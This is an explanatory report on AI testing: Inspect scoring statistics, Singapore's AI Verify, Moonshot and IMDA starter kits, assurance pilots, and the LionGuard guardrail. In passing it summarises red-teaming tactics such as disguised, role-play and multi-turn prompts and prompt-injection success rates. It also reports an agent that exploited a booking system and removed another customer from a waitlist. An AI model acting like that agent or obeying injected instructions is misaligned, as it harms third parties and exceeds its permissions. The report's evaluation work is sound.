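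If the same proportions held in a longer test, the paired interval would exclude zero at a little over 250 questions, while the unpaired interval would need about 470. Pairing needs no extra data when the log already contains both models' answers to each question.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten, so they provide less information than ten independent questions would. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an option to group such questions so that the standard error accounts for their dependence.

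A league table of ten models contains 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally good, a tester who checked every pair at the 95% level would expect to find about two false differences. Abbas and colleagues warn that tables of average scores without margins of error can present noise as a ranking.

### How many times to ask each question

The invented comparison also assumed one run per question. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so a tester can ask each question several times. In Inspect, each repetition is called an epoch. By default, Inspect averages each question's scores across epochs before combining scores across questions, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*.

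Repetition reduces the noise within each question but doesn't change which questions are in the test. Abbas and colleagues therefore use a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, to choose the number of runs, K:

mean within-question variance / K ≪ variance between questions

The sign ≪ means "is much smaller than". To estimate the two variances, a tester runs a pilot in which the model answers 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each.

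Another invented example shows why the rule works. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The variance within a question is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so it is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, with a mean of 0.15. The average score is 0.60 and each group lies 0.30 away from it, so the variance between questions is 0.30², or 0.09. With 200 questions, the standard error of the overall score is:

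SE = √((0.09 + 0.15/K) / 200)

One run per question gives a standard error of 0.035, and five runs reduce it to 0.024. Doubling the runs to ten reduces it only to 0.023. Even unlimited runs could not bring it below 0.021, because that part of the error comes from having only 200 questions. A tester who wants more precision after five runs should usually write more questions.

A fixed K also repeats questions that the model always answers the same way as many times as questions where its answers vary. Inspect lets users skip items or repetitions based on the results so far, and UK AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that the log records each skipped item. AISI's add-on package optstop uses this approach to stop sampling a question or group of questions once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because in a test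 of dangerous abilities one rare success may be the most important result.

*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind optstop, reports that the tool cut an evaluation with 200 items and ten epochs from 2,000 runs to between 60 and 860, a reduction of 57% to 97%, and that the overall conclusions matched those of the full evaluation. Part of the saving comes from the generous starting plan of ten runs per item, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that a plan with fewer runs would leave less to save. The benchmarks it names (MATH, GPQA Diamond and WritingBench) rely on written answers, so they are weak evidence about savings on long agent tests, where each run costs far more.

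### What the software leaves to its user

Inspect can run any of the 200 tests in the collection, but the user has to know which ones matter. A company launching a customer-service agent has good reason to run AgentDojo and little reason to run a graduate-level science test, whereas an agency worried about chemical weapons might do the opposite. The software also doesn't stop anyone from running twenty tests, publishing the five best results, and keeping the other fifteen logs on their own computers.

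The user also decides how many tokens the model may use on each item. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives an example with a cap of roughly 500,000. In tests of hacking ability, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling hypothetically added five points, raising the cap from 500,000 to eight million tokens, which is four doublings, would add twenty. AISI's samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, but the pattern means that a low score under a tight cap is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. However, results from a high budget may reflect what a well-funded attacker could do better than what an ordinary user could.

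The same runs can produce very different headline scores, depending on how repeated attempts are combined. Inspect averages them by default. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes another common measure, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts. With five attempts, a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 30% by the first measure and 83% by the second. The average is more useful to somebody who needs the model to work every time, while the second measure is more useful to somebody worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

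Finally, someone has to decide what score is acceptable, based on what the system will be allowed to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's goal in 8.5% of Inspect's AgentDojo tests. A business might tolerate that rate in an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to check, but giving the same assistant control of a bank account would be reckless.

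## How do Singapore's AI Verify tools test AI applications?

Inspect suits testers who can program. Singapore's tools mainly serve companies that use AI models in products, such as customer-service chatbots or programs that screen job applicants. The person who approves such a product may work in compliance and never write code, so the tools include checklists, point-and-click tests and long written guides as well as software.

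An application also has parts that a test of the model alone would miss, including the documents it searches, the filters around the model and the developer's standing instructions. If a bank's chatbot quotes last year's fees because nobody updated its documents, the model may be working correctly. The acceptable error rate also depends on what the application is used for. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) notes that a medical diagnosis app and a general enquiry app need different levels of accuracy.

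### AI Verify's checklist

AI Verify began in May 2022 as a pilot for older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants. It covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being.

The current version, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, breaks each principle into outcomes, processes that should produce them, and evidence that the company carried out the processes. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users receive accessible information about the system's purpose, limits and risks. One process for achieving this is writing an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. For each process, the company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A"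 and can add an explanation. The framework has 106 of these process checks, including 17 on safety and only one on explainability.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a company receives after testing, using a fictional lender whose model predicts whether an applicant will default. On the 85 checks in that earlier version of the checklist, the lender answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The report lists the missing processes and explains the risks but still counts the checklist as complete, so a company can get a finished report even if it answers "No" to a third of the checks.

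A "Yes" means the company has documents to support its answer. It is weaker evidence that the process works, since a lender could have a well-written policy on bias that its staff ignore. External auditors can use the framework to check a client's answers, but a company can also complete it alone.

### The three technical tests

AI Verify also tests the model itself for explainability, robustness and fairness. The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The sample lender's chart has eight inputs, including income, loan amount, gender and race. The report suggests sharing these factors with stakeholders, or grouping them into broader categories if the details are confidential. In this case, grouping could hide that race affects the predictions.

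The robustness test alters the test data and measures how much accuracy falls. The sample model's accuracy drops from 50% to 26%, and the report suggests ways to make the model more robust.

The fairness test compares the model's results for different groups. Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows who repaid. It asks the model which of them it would have approved. These numbers are invented:

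| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 points |
| Approval rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 points |
| Rejected borrowers who defaulted | 34 of 40 (85%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 25 points |
| Good borrowers whom the model approved | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 30 points |

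The groups repaid equally often, but the model would have turned away 24 good borrowers from group B and only six from group A. A lender that looked only at the false discovery rate, the share of approved borrowers who failed to repay, would see no gap. The sample report has two measures, this one and negative predictive value, which is the share of rejections that were correct. Negative predictive value would have differed by 25 points between the groups.

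AI Verify uses a decision tree to help the company choose its measures. The company then decides how large a gap is acceptable, and should also consider the sample size. With 100 borrowers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap in approvals runs from about 6 to 34 points.

A model can have small fairness gaps and still be inaccurate. In the sample report, every gap is four percentage points or less, but the model's accuracy is 50%, which a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

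The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that there is no pass or fail. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, also said that the framework does not guarantee that a tested system "will be free from risks or biases or is completely safe". IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* repeats this warning. A completed report therefore shows that a company ran certain tests and answered certain questions, and a customer has to read the answers to judge whether the product is safe.

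The technical tests work on models that learn from labelled examples to sort cases or predict a number, but not on chatbots. In May 2025 the foundation extended the checklist to generative AI, which produces text or images, but it offers a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for technical tests of language-model applications.

### How Project Moonshot runs a test

Moonshot combines benchmarks, automated red teaming and a standard report, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2024). Its packaged tests are called cookbooks. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses the Data Disclosure cookbook, which tests whether an application reveals information it should protect.

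The user first selects an endpoint, the online address where Moonshot will send its prompts, and enters an access key. The user then picks the cookbook and enters a second key for the model that will grade the answers, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o in the example. After naming the run and choosing how many prompts to send, the user clicks "Run". Moonshot then produces a grade from A to E, a report and a detailed file of results.

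This is much easier than writing an Inspect task, but the user still has to understand what the grade covers. IMDA says in its guide that generic public benchmarks won't cover the particular sensitive data an application can access, such as a company's customer records. An A for data disclosure is therefore weak evidence that those records are safe. The company would need to add prompts that try to extract them. Fake records are preferable for this test, because any answer that leaks a real record would also go to the outside company whose model does the grading.

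Moonshot's developers also have to pair each set of prompts with a suitable grader. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, they chose Llama Guard 2, a model that missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives they considered. Users can measure something else with the same prompts, such as how often the application refuses to answer, by substituting another grader and writing new criteria.

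A benchmark can miss failures that nobody anticipated or that appear only in a long conversation. Automated red teaming looks for these failures with software that generates or rewrites prompts to provoke a bad response. The software might disguise a forbidden request with odd spelling, wrap it in a role-play, or build up to it over several messages. Someone then examines the successful attacks to see what needs fixing. As with AgentDojo, a good result may only mean that the attacks were weak.

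### The Starter Kit for language-model applications

A company that has Moonshot still needs to know which tests to run and what to do with the results. IMDA's Starter Kit is a voluntary guide to this, mainly for testing before launch. IMDA published a draft in May 2025 and, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, consulted on it for four weeks. It released version 1.0 in January 2026.

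Testing has three steps. The company identifies the relevant risks and sets a passing mark for each, runs the tests, and then decides whether the results are good enough. The draft covered four risks, and the final version added the risk of bias in decision making.

| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions within its subject, and questions outside it that it should not answer by inventing something | The system that searches for documents |
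| Bias in decision making | Compare results across groups, and change one personal attribute to see whether the decision changes | Model, standing instructions, input filters |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content it produces, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, standing instructions |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it refuses too much | Filters, standing instructions |
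| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by a user, and attacks hidden in material that the application reads | Filters, standing instructions |

IMDA calls the first kind of test "output testing" and the second "component testing." Component testing can find faults even when the application gives the right answer. A chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document and still answer correctly, perhaps because the answer was in the model's training data, but then fail on the next question. To find the cause of a fault, the tester can check one component alone or switch it off and see what changes.

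Without the tests for over-refusal, a company could get a perfect safety score with a useless application that never leaks data because it refuses every request.

IMDA sets no universal passing mark because the right one depends on the application. This is reasonable, but it lets a company choose an easy mark. Setting the mark before seeing the results at least makes it harder to lower afterwards.

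The kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more testing of unusual cases when the stakes are high. Samples of this size can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. If an application passes all 50 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 6%, using a 95% confidence limit. With 200 passes, the limit is about 1.5%.

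For rare faults, the kit repeats a mistake from the report on an earlier pilot. Both say that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. But if each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 prompts is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens IMDA's point that companies can't find every rare fault by sending prompts at random, but anyone who planned a test with the published figure would stop far too early.

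IMDA plans to add the recommended tests to Moonshot gradually. The January 2026 kit lists ten benchmarks, but only two were available in Moonshot at the time. IMDA was still developing five, including tests of Singaporean law and of content that is harmful or illegal in Singapore. The list contains no benchmarks for bias or data leakage, because IMDA considers those risks too dependent on the application. For now, a company that follows the whole kit has to build many of its own tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* still describes the four risks from the draft kit.

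### Testing how an agent reached its result

On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. Its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. If this had got its user a place, a test that checked only for a booking would have passed the agent.

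The new kit therefore examines the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) lists what a tester should check: the tools the agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made, any wrong or unauthorised actions, whether it respected its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. In the gym example, the log should show that the agent changed another customer's booking, which it had no reason to do.

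Like AISI's transcript analysis with Inspect Scout, this approach depends on a complete log. It also requires the company to decide in advance what the agent may do. A log might show that an AI travel agent opened a customer's passport details, but the tester can't judge whether that was appropriate without knowing whether the booking required them.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Much of the advice in the first Starter Kit came from a trial on real products. Between February and May 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

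The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says that 16 of the applications were already live, though seven were in beta or available only to selected users. Most helped employees summarise documents, search for information or extract data. Only three used a language model to direct an agent's work. A person checked the output in 12 of the 17 cases, so the pilot is better evidence about assistants for staff than about systems that act alone.

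An outside firm had to test each application, but IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. The published report explains how the companies tested but not how well their products did. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which might not have wanted a public body to hold a list of their failures. It also means outsiders can't tell whether the tests found serious faults or whether anyone fixed them.

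#### Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks for each patient. Softserve, the testing firm, compared the application's final output with one prepared by a medical expert. It also compared the facts that the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts. In a third test, it ran the extracted facts through the decision tree behind the standard medical guideline and checked the resulting recommendation.

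Suppose a report mentions four polyps and the application recommends the wrong date for the next examination. If the application extracted "two polyps", it misread the report. If it extracted "four", it probably misapplied the guideline. The hospital would need a different fix in each case, and a single score for the final summary wouldn't show which one.

The two extra tests used ordinary Python scripts, so they also reduced the hospital's reliance on a language model as the grader. A general completeness score might treat every fact in a summary as equally important, but a missing polyp count could make the whole summary unsafe. Clinicians have to specify such priorities because the testing firm may not know them. The hospital had historical records to test with, but people had to relabel some of them before the scripts could use them.

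#### Changi Airport

Two firms tested Changi Airport's public chatbot, AskMax. PRISM Eval used automated red teaming, making thousands of attempts to draw out bad responses in six areas of content safety. Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers. It created user personas with input from the airport's staff, then used people and language models to write many unusual but realistic questions.

The testers used the simulation to check for invented answers, toxic content and unnecessary refusals. To measure unnecessary refusals, they counted the refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, given its job and the documents available to it. Red teaming alone would have been a poor way to find this fault, since refusing is usually the correct response to an attack.

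#### What the participants learned

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Public benchmarks can't contain questions about a company's internal documents, so participants mostly used them only for general risks such as toxic content or insecure code. For everything else, they adapted old records, wrote new test cases or generated them with a language model. Most firms used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total over two to four weeks.

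The report advises companies to start from the harm that matters in their application. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for public bodies in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Its tester, AIDX, started with sample prompts and developed attacks specific to that setting. Fourtitude would have learned little about this risk from a high score on a general American benchmark.

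Participants also had to look closely at what a measure meant. Faithfulness, a common one, compares an answer with its source documents. Suppose the airport's chatbot says a lounge opens at six, but its documents don't mention opening hours. The answer fails if faithfulness means that the documents must support every claim, but passes if it means only that they must not contradict any. Two testers using different definitions of faithfulness could therefore give the same chatbot very different scores.

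Most testers used language models as graders, often with people checking a sample of the grades. (The report's text gives 14 testers using such graders and 13 using human reviewers, but its table reverses the numbers.) PwC, which tested applications for two banks, warned that a grader might favour answers from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this happen. The foundation concluded that human review alone is too slow for large tests, but that automatic graders need regular checks against expert judgement.

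Some of this advice comes from firms that sell testing and had an interest in recommending more of it. Their complaints about data are easier to trust because they describe a problem in the firms' own work. The pilot provides less evidence about Moonshot itself, because ten testers used their own proprietary platforms and the others used custom scripts and existing software libraries.

### From pilot to assurance sandbox

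In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Here "sandbox" means a supervised trial. Tests run on the deployer's or the testing firm's systems, and the scheme doesn't supply an isolated computing environment.

The rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep test results confidential and allow regulators to observe only if the participant agrees. The sandbox doesn't certify the application. Moonshot and the Starter Kit are both optional, but the organisers ask participants who didn't use Moonshot for a test it supported to explain why. Their answers could show whether testers find the tool inadequate or prefer their own.

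By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. That total probably includes the original 17, since the latest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. MangaChat tested a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people. Kasikorn Business Technology Group tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

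These uses are riskier and more varied than summarising documents for office staff, so the public loses more from the confidentiality rule. A parent can learn that the testing firm AIDX examined MangaChat, but the scheme doesn't require either company to publish what the tests found.

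## How does a government-built guardrail work, and how well?

A guardrail checks live messages, so its mistakes affect users directly. It can let a harmful message through or block a harmless question. GovTech has published a detailed account of LionGuard, its guardrail for Singapore's languages, and outside researchers have since tested it, so there is some evidence of how often it makes each mistake.

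### What general filters miss

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of "ceca", a Singlish slur for people from India that a general filter can easily miss. The word comes from the initials of a trade agreement between India and Singapore.

The first LionGuard was built from 138,000 comments from a Singaporean forum and Reddit. Three language models labelled the comments and rated only about 6% unsafe, even though half came from threads likely to contain unsafe text. On the comments held back for testing, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe ones, while OpenAI's moderation filter caught 56%. But LionGuard also raised more false alarms. Only 63% of its flags were correct, compared with 74% of OpenAI's.

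People disagree about the right answers too. Foo and Khoo hired workers who understood Singlish and had three of them label each of about 12,000 comments. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe in only 53% of cases.

### From a message to a score

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter that replaced the first version. The filter first uses an embedding model from OpenAI to turn a message into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, even in different languages. A small classifier then turns the list into scores for different kinds of harm.

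LionGuard's classifier has 0.85 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, while LlamaGuard 3, an open filter from Meta, has 8 billion. GovTech can retrain the classifier in under two minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas adapting LlamaGuard 3 to the same job took 16 hours on a specialised chip. The comparison leaves out the work of creating the embedding model, which OpenAI had already done.

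The scores cover six kinds of harm, four of which have two levels of severity.

| Harm | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Unsuitable for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm or suicide |
| Other misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | One level only | |
| Physical violence | One level only | |

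For each harm with two levels, the classifier produces two probabilities:

p₁ = the probability that the message reaches at least level 1

p₂ = the probability that it reaches level 2

0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

The severe score can't exceed the mild one because any message that reaches level 2 has also reached level 1. Suppose a message mocking an ethnic group gets a p₁ of 0.90 and a p₂ of 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, LionGuard would flag it as discriminatory but not as hate speech. If the message also called for violence against the group, both scores should be high.

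The classifier also gives each message an overall score for being unsafe, which is all that many developers need. This score sometimes conflicts with the scores for separate harms. In one set of Singlish texts, the overall score flagged about 10% of messages for which every separate harm score stayed below the cut-off. A developer would know that LionGuard had blocked such a message but not why. Tan and colleagues consider these conflicts harmless because "no harmful text escapes moderation". Comparing two outputs of the same classifier can't establish that, because both scores can be too low for the same harmful message.

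The definitions of harm follow Singaporean law and policy. Under the labelling instructions, abuse is hateful only if it targets one of eight protected traits, which come from the constitution and national employment guidelines. Sexuality isn't among them, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult. (The first LionGuard included sexual orientation in its definition of hate.) LionGuard 2 can still flag such abuse as unsafe, but an application that blocks hate and allows insults would let it through.

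### How GovTech trained it

The training set has 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums and 3,776 come from public English datasets. The other 2,098 are local comments that a language model rewrote as requests to a chatbot.

Labelling them all by hand would have been slow, so GovTech looked for language models that could do the work instead. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the models. Six people fluent in Singlish and six language models labelled the same 50 examples. The team then left out one person at a time and checked whether each model agreed with the other five people at least as well as the person left out did. The three best models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

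All three models labelled every training text, and GovTech discarded the texts they disagreed on. This probably removed many wrong labels, but it also left the classifier with fewer borderline messages to learn from. Fifty examples is also a small sample for choosing the models that labelled everything else.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that a filter flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. A filter can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the most blatant abuse, so researchers often combine the two in a single number called F1:

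F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81, which gives an F1 of 0.71. OpenAI's filter had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.56, which gives an F1 of 0.64. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but a school might care more about recall and a busy public help desk more about precision.

### Results on 17 benchmarks

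Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with the first LionGuard and six filters from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 benchmarks. These are GovTech's internal test, three Singaporean datasets that each count as four benchmarks because they come in four languages, and four general English datasets. The table shows some of the F1 scores as percentages.

| Test | LionGuard 2 | Best filter from another organisation |
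|---|---|---|
| GovTech's internal test | 77.0 | 57.1 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 69.6 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) |
| BeaverTails, English | 73.7 | 76.4 (Amazon) |
| OpenAI's moderation test, English | 70.5 | 82.2 (Meta) |
| SORRY-Bench, English | 73.7 | 62.5 (Meta) |
| SimpleSafetyTests, English | 100.0 | 98.0 (Meta) |

LionGuard 2 also leads in Chinese and Malay on RabakBench, but the paper reports these two scores inconsistently. One table gives 87.8 for Chinese and 78.4 for Malay, and another reverses them. The conference version, Tan and colleagues' *LIONGUARD 2* (2025), has the same mismatch. LionGuard 2 comes first either way, because no competitor scored above 74.0 in either language.

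LionGuard 2's English results are less impressive than they look, because the two tests it wins, SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only unsafe prompts. A filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them. LionGuard 2 loses on the two English tests that also contain safe prompts.

The evidence that local training data helped is stronger. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the English datasets alone and 81.5 for both. Machine translation was a poor substitute for real text. When GovTech added Malay and Tamil translations of the Singlish comments, the score on RabakBench's Tamil texts fell from 50.9 to 23.1. The team suspects that the translating model softened the abuse or got its meaning wrong.

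People also misspell words, sometimes to get past a filter. To test how well filters handle this, GovTech made five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench and added random changes to capital letters, punctuation and spelling. LionGuard 2's score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. However, random errors are easier to handle than the deliberate rewriting a red team would do.

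### The test by native speakers

GovTech also asked native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write 391 difficult cases, such as harmless requests that contain dangerous words. This test is smaller than RabakBench but has the advantage that people wrote and labelled the cases.

In Chinese, LionGuard 2 judged 100 of 117 cases correctly and Microsoft's filter got 95 right. A lead of five cases could easily be luck. Even if the filters differed on only five cases and LionGuard 2 was right on all of them, two equally accurate filters would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 16. LionGuard 2's lead in Malay is more convincing, at 132 of 166 cases against 117.

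In Tamil, LionGuard 2 got only 44 of 108 cases right. Since 72 of the cases were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have done much better. Tan and colleagues place LionGuard 2 in the middle of the six filters on Tamil, but that ranking depends on an apparent misprint. The paper gives Microsoft's filter an F1 of 25.7, the same as Amazon's in the row above. But Microsoft's filter judged 67% of the Tamil cases correctly, so its F1 must be at least 53. That would put LionGuard 2, with an F1 of 41.1, in fourth place.

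Over all three languages, Microsoft's filter scored slightly higher than LionGuard 2, with an F1 of 74.2 against 72.7. An agency that serves many Tamil speakers should therefore not rely on LionGuard 2 alone.

### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Most test sets contain far more unsafe messages than a real service receives. In an invented example, a public chatbot gets 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe. Its filter catches 88 of the unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe ones.

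| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 495 | 583 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,405 | 9,417 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 583 flags are right, so precision is about 15%. Recall is 88%, and F1 is about 26%.

If the same filter receives 10,000 messages, 76.6% of them unsafe as in RabakBench, it catches 6,741 of the 7,660 unsafe messages and wrongly flags 117 of the 2,340 safe ones. Precision is now 98% and F1 is 93%. The filter itself hasn't improved, but it has fewer safe messages to flag wrongly.

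When unsafe messages are rare, precision therefore depends more on false alarms than on misses. If the filter in the first example caught all 100 unsafe messages, its precision would rise only to 17%, but if it instead wrongly flagged just 1% of safe messages, its precision would rise to 47%.

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens to flagged messages. A moderator looking for abuse would rather read 583 messages than 10,000. But if the chatbot automatically refuses every flagged message, it blocks 495 harmless requests to stop 88 harmful ones.

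### How fair was GovTech's comparison?

LionGuard 2's makers ran the comparison and also built RabakBench, the source of its most striking results. RabakBench has 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The three language models that labelled LionGuard 2's training data also labelled these texts. If all three mislabel mild grumbling as an insult, LionGuard 2 learns to do the same, and RabakBench counts that mistake as correct. Chua and colleagues compared the models' labels with human ones and found substantial but far from perfect agreement.

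The choice of texts also favoured LionGuard 2. The team used language models to write some of the Singlish texts to fool five existing filters (the first LionGuard and filters from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). None of the texts were designed to fool LionGuard 2.

RabakBench's high share of unsafe texts also makes F1 hard to interpret. A filter that flagged every text would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 76.6%, for an F1 of about 87. LionGuard 2's F1 in Singlish is 88.1. It may raise far fewer false alarms than that filter would, but we can't tell from F1 alone.

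Each company also defines harm differently, which complicates the comparison. GovTech had to map the other filters' categories onto its own six, and it didn't count their warnings about anything outside those six, such as personal data or medical advice. Some mapping is unavoidable, but LionGuard 2 had learned GovTech's definitions from thousands of examples, while the other filters had not been trained on those definitions.

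GovTech also used a cut-off of 0.5 for every filter. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) found that some filters do best with a cut-off near 0.1. On its English prompts about Southeast Asian topics, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 89.1 and OpenAI's filter had 54.0. But on a measure that combines precision and recall at every possible cut-off, they scored 95.8 and 95.3. OpenAI's filter separated safe from unsafe prompts almost as well as LionGuard 2, so a customer could have closed most of the F1 gap by changing the cut-off.

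Foo and Khoo used a similar measure to test the first LionGuard on Singlish, where it scored 0.819 against 0.675 for OpenAI's filter. So the advantage in Singlish probably doesn't come only from the cut-off, although the answer key in that test also came from language models.

### Tests from outside GovTech

Tasawong and colleagues work at AI Singapore, Google and VISTEC, a Thai research institute. They are independent of GovTech but not of the Singaporean state, whose National Research Foundation supported the work. Google also makes competing filters. Native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, so this test has a better answer key than RabakBench.

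| Prompts | LionGuard 2's F1 | Safe prompts it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English, on Singaporean topics | 88.6 | 4.8% |
| Tamil, on Singaporean topics | 44.4 | 23.3% |
| Malay, on Malaysian topics | 80.2 | 11.2% |
| English, from general safety tests | 81.1 | 46.2% |
| Malay, from general safety tests | 76.8 | 45.0% |
| Tamil, from general safety tests | 50.3 | 37.8% |

The first row supports GovTech, since 88.6 is the highest F1 among the 14 specialised filters with a published result for those prompts. The Tamil rows confirm the weakness GovTech itself reported.

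The false alarms on general English prompts are more worrying. If the filter in the earlier example wrongly flagged 46.2% of safe messages, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. LionGuard 2's false alarm rate in ordinary use could well be closer to 5% than to 46%, though, because the safe prompts in that set come from existing safety tests and probably look more suspicious than what most people type into a government chatbot.

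LionGuard 2 also did poorly on chatbots' replies, although GovTech recommends it for screening replies as well as requests. On English replies from the general safety tests, it scored 73.9 on the measure that covers every cut-off, while Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 92.1. LionGuard 2 was trained mainly on short forum comments, which may explain some of the gap.

Two months later, much of the same team released a competing filter. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, report that their largest model averaged 80.0 on prompts about Southeast Asian culture, against 65.7 for LionGuard 2. This adds little independent evidence, because the team reused its earlier benchmark and had its own product to promote. The average also includes languages that LionGuard 2 doesn't claim to support, such as Thai and Burmese, and requests for misleading content, which isn't one of the six harms LionGuard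 2 covers.

Neither test includes Singlish or Chinese. GovTech built LionGuard mainly for Singlish, and there the evidence still comes from its own tests.

### LionGuard in government services

Singaporean agencies can use LionGuard through Sentinel, the guardrail service on GovTech's AI Guardian platform. A developer adds it to the request an application sends to a language model. LionGuard can then check the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the user.

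Tan and colleagues say that deployment inside government validates the design. Deployment does show that the filter is practical to run, but they don't report how it affected live services, such as how many messages it blocked, how many of those blocks were right or whether users saw less harmful text. GovTech could find out by having people label a random sample of real messages, including some that LionGuard had let through.

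An agency can use Litmus to look for faults before launch and Sentinel to catch what remains. LionGuard can also judge replies during testing. If an agency used LionGuard both in testing and after launch, anything it missed the first time, such as a Tamil insult, would probably get past it again.

Besides harmful text, an agency may want to block requests outside an application's purpose, such as asking a tax chatbot for a recipe. GovTech has an off-topic filter for these.

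Outsiders can get some parts of this system but not others.

| Part | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2's classifier and two variants | Anyone can download them, for research and public-interest purposes |
| The 2,098 rewritten comments | Public |
| The rest of the training data | GovTech keeps its full training set private, citing privacy and copyright |
| RabakBench and its scoring code | Public |
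| LionGuard as a live service | Government applications only |
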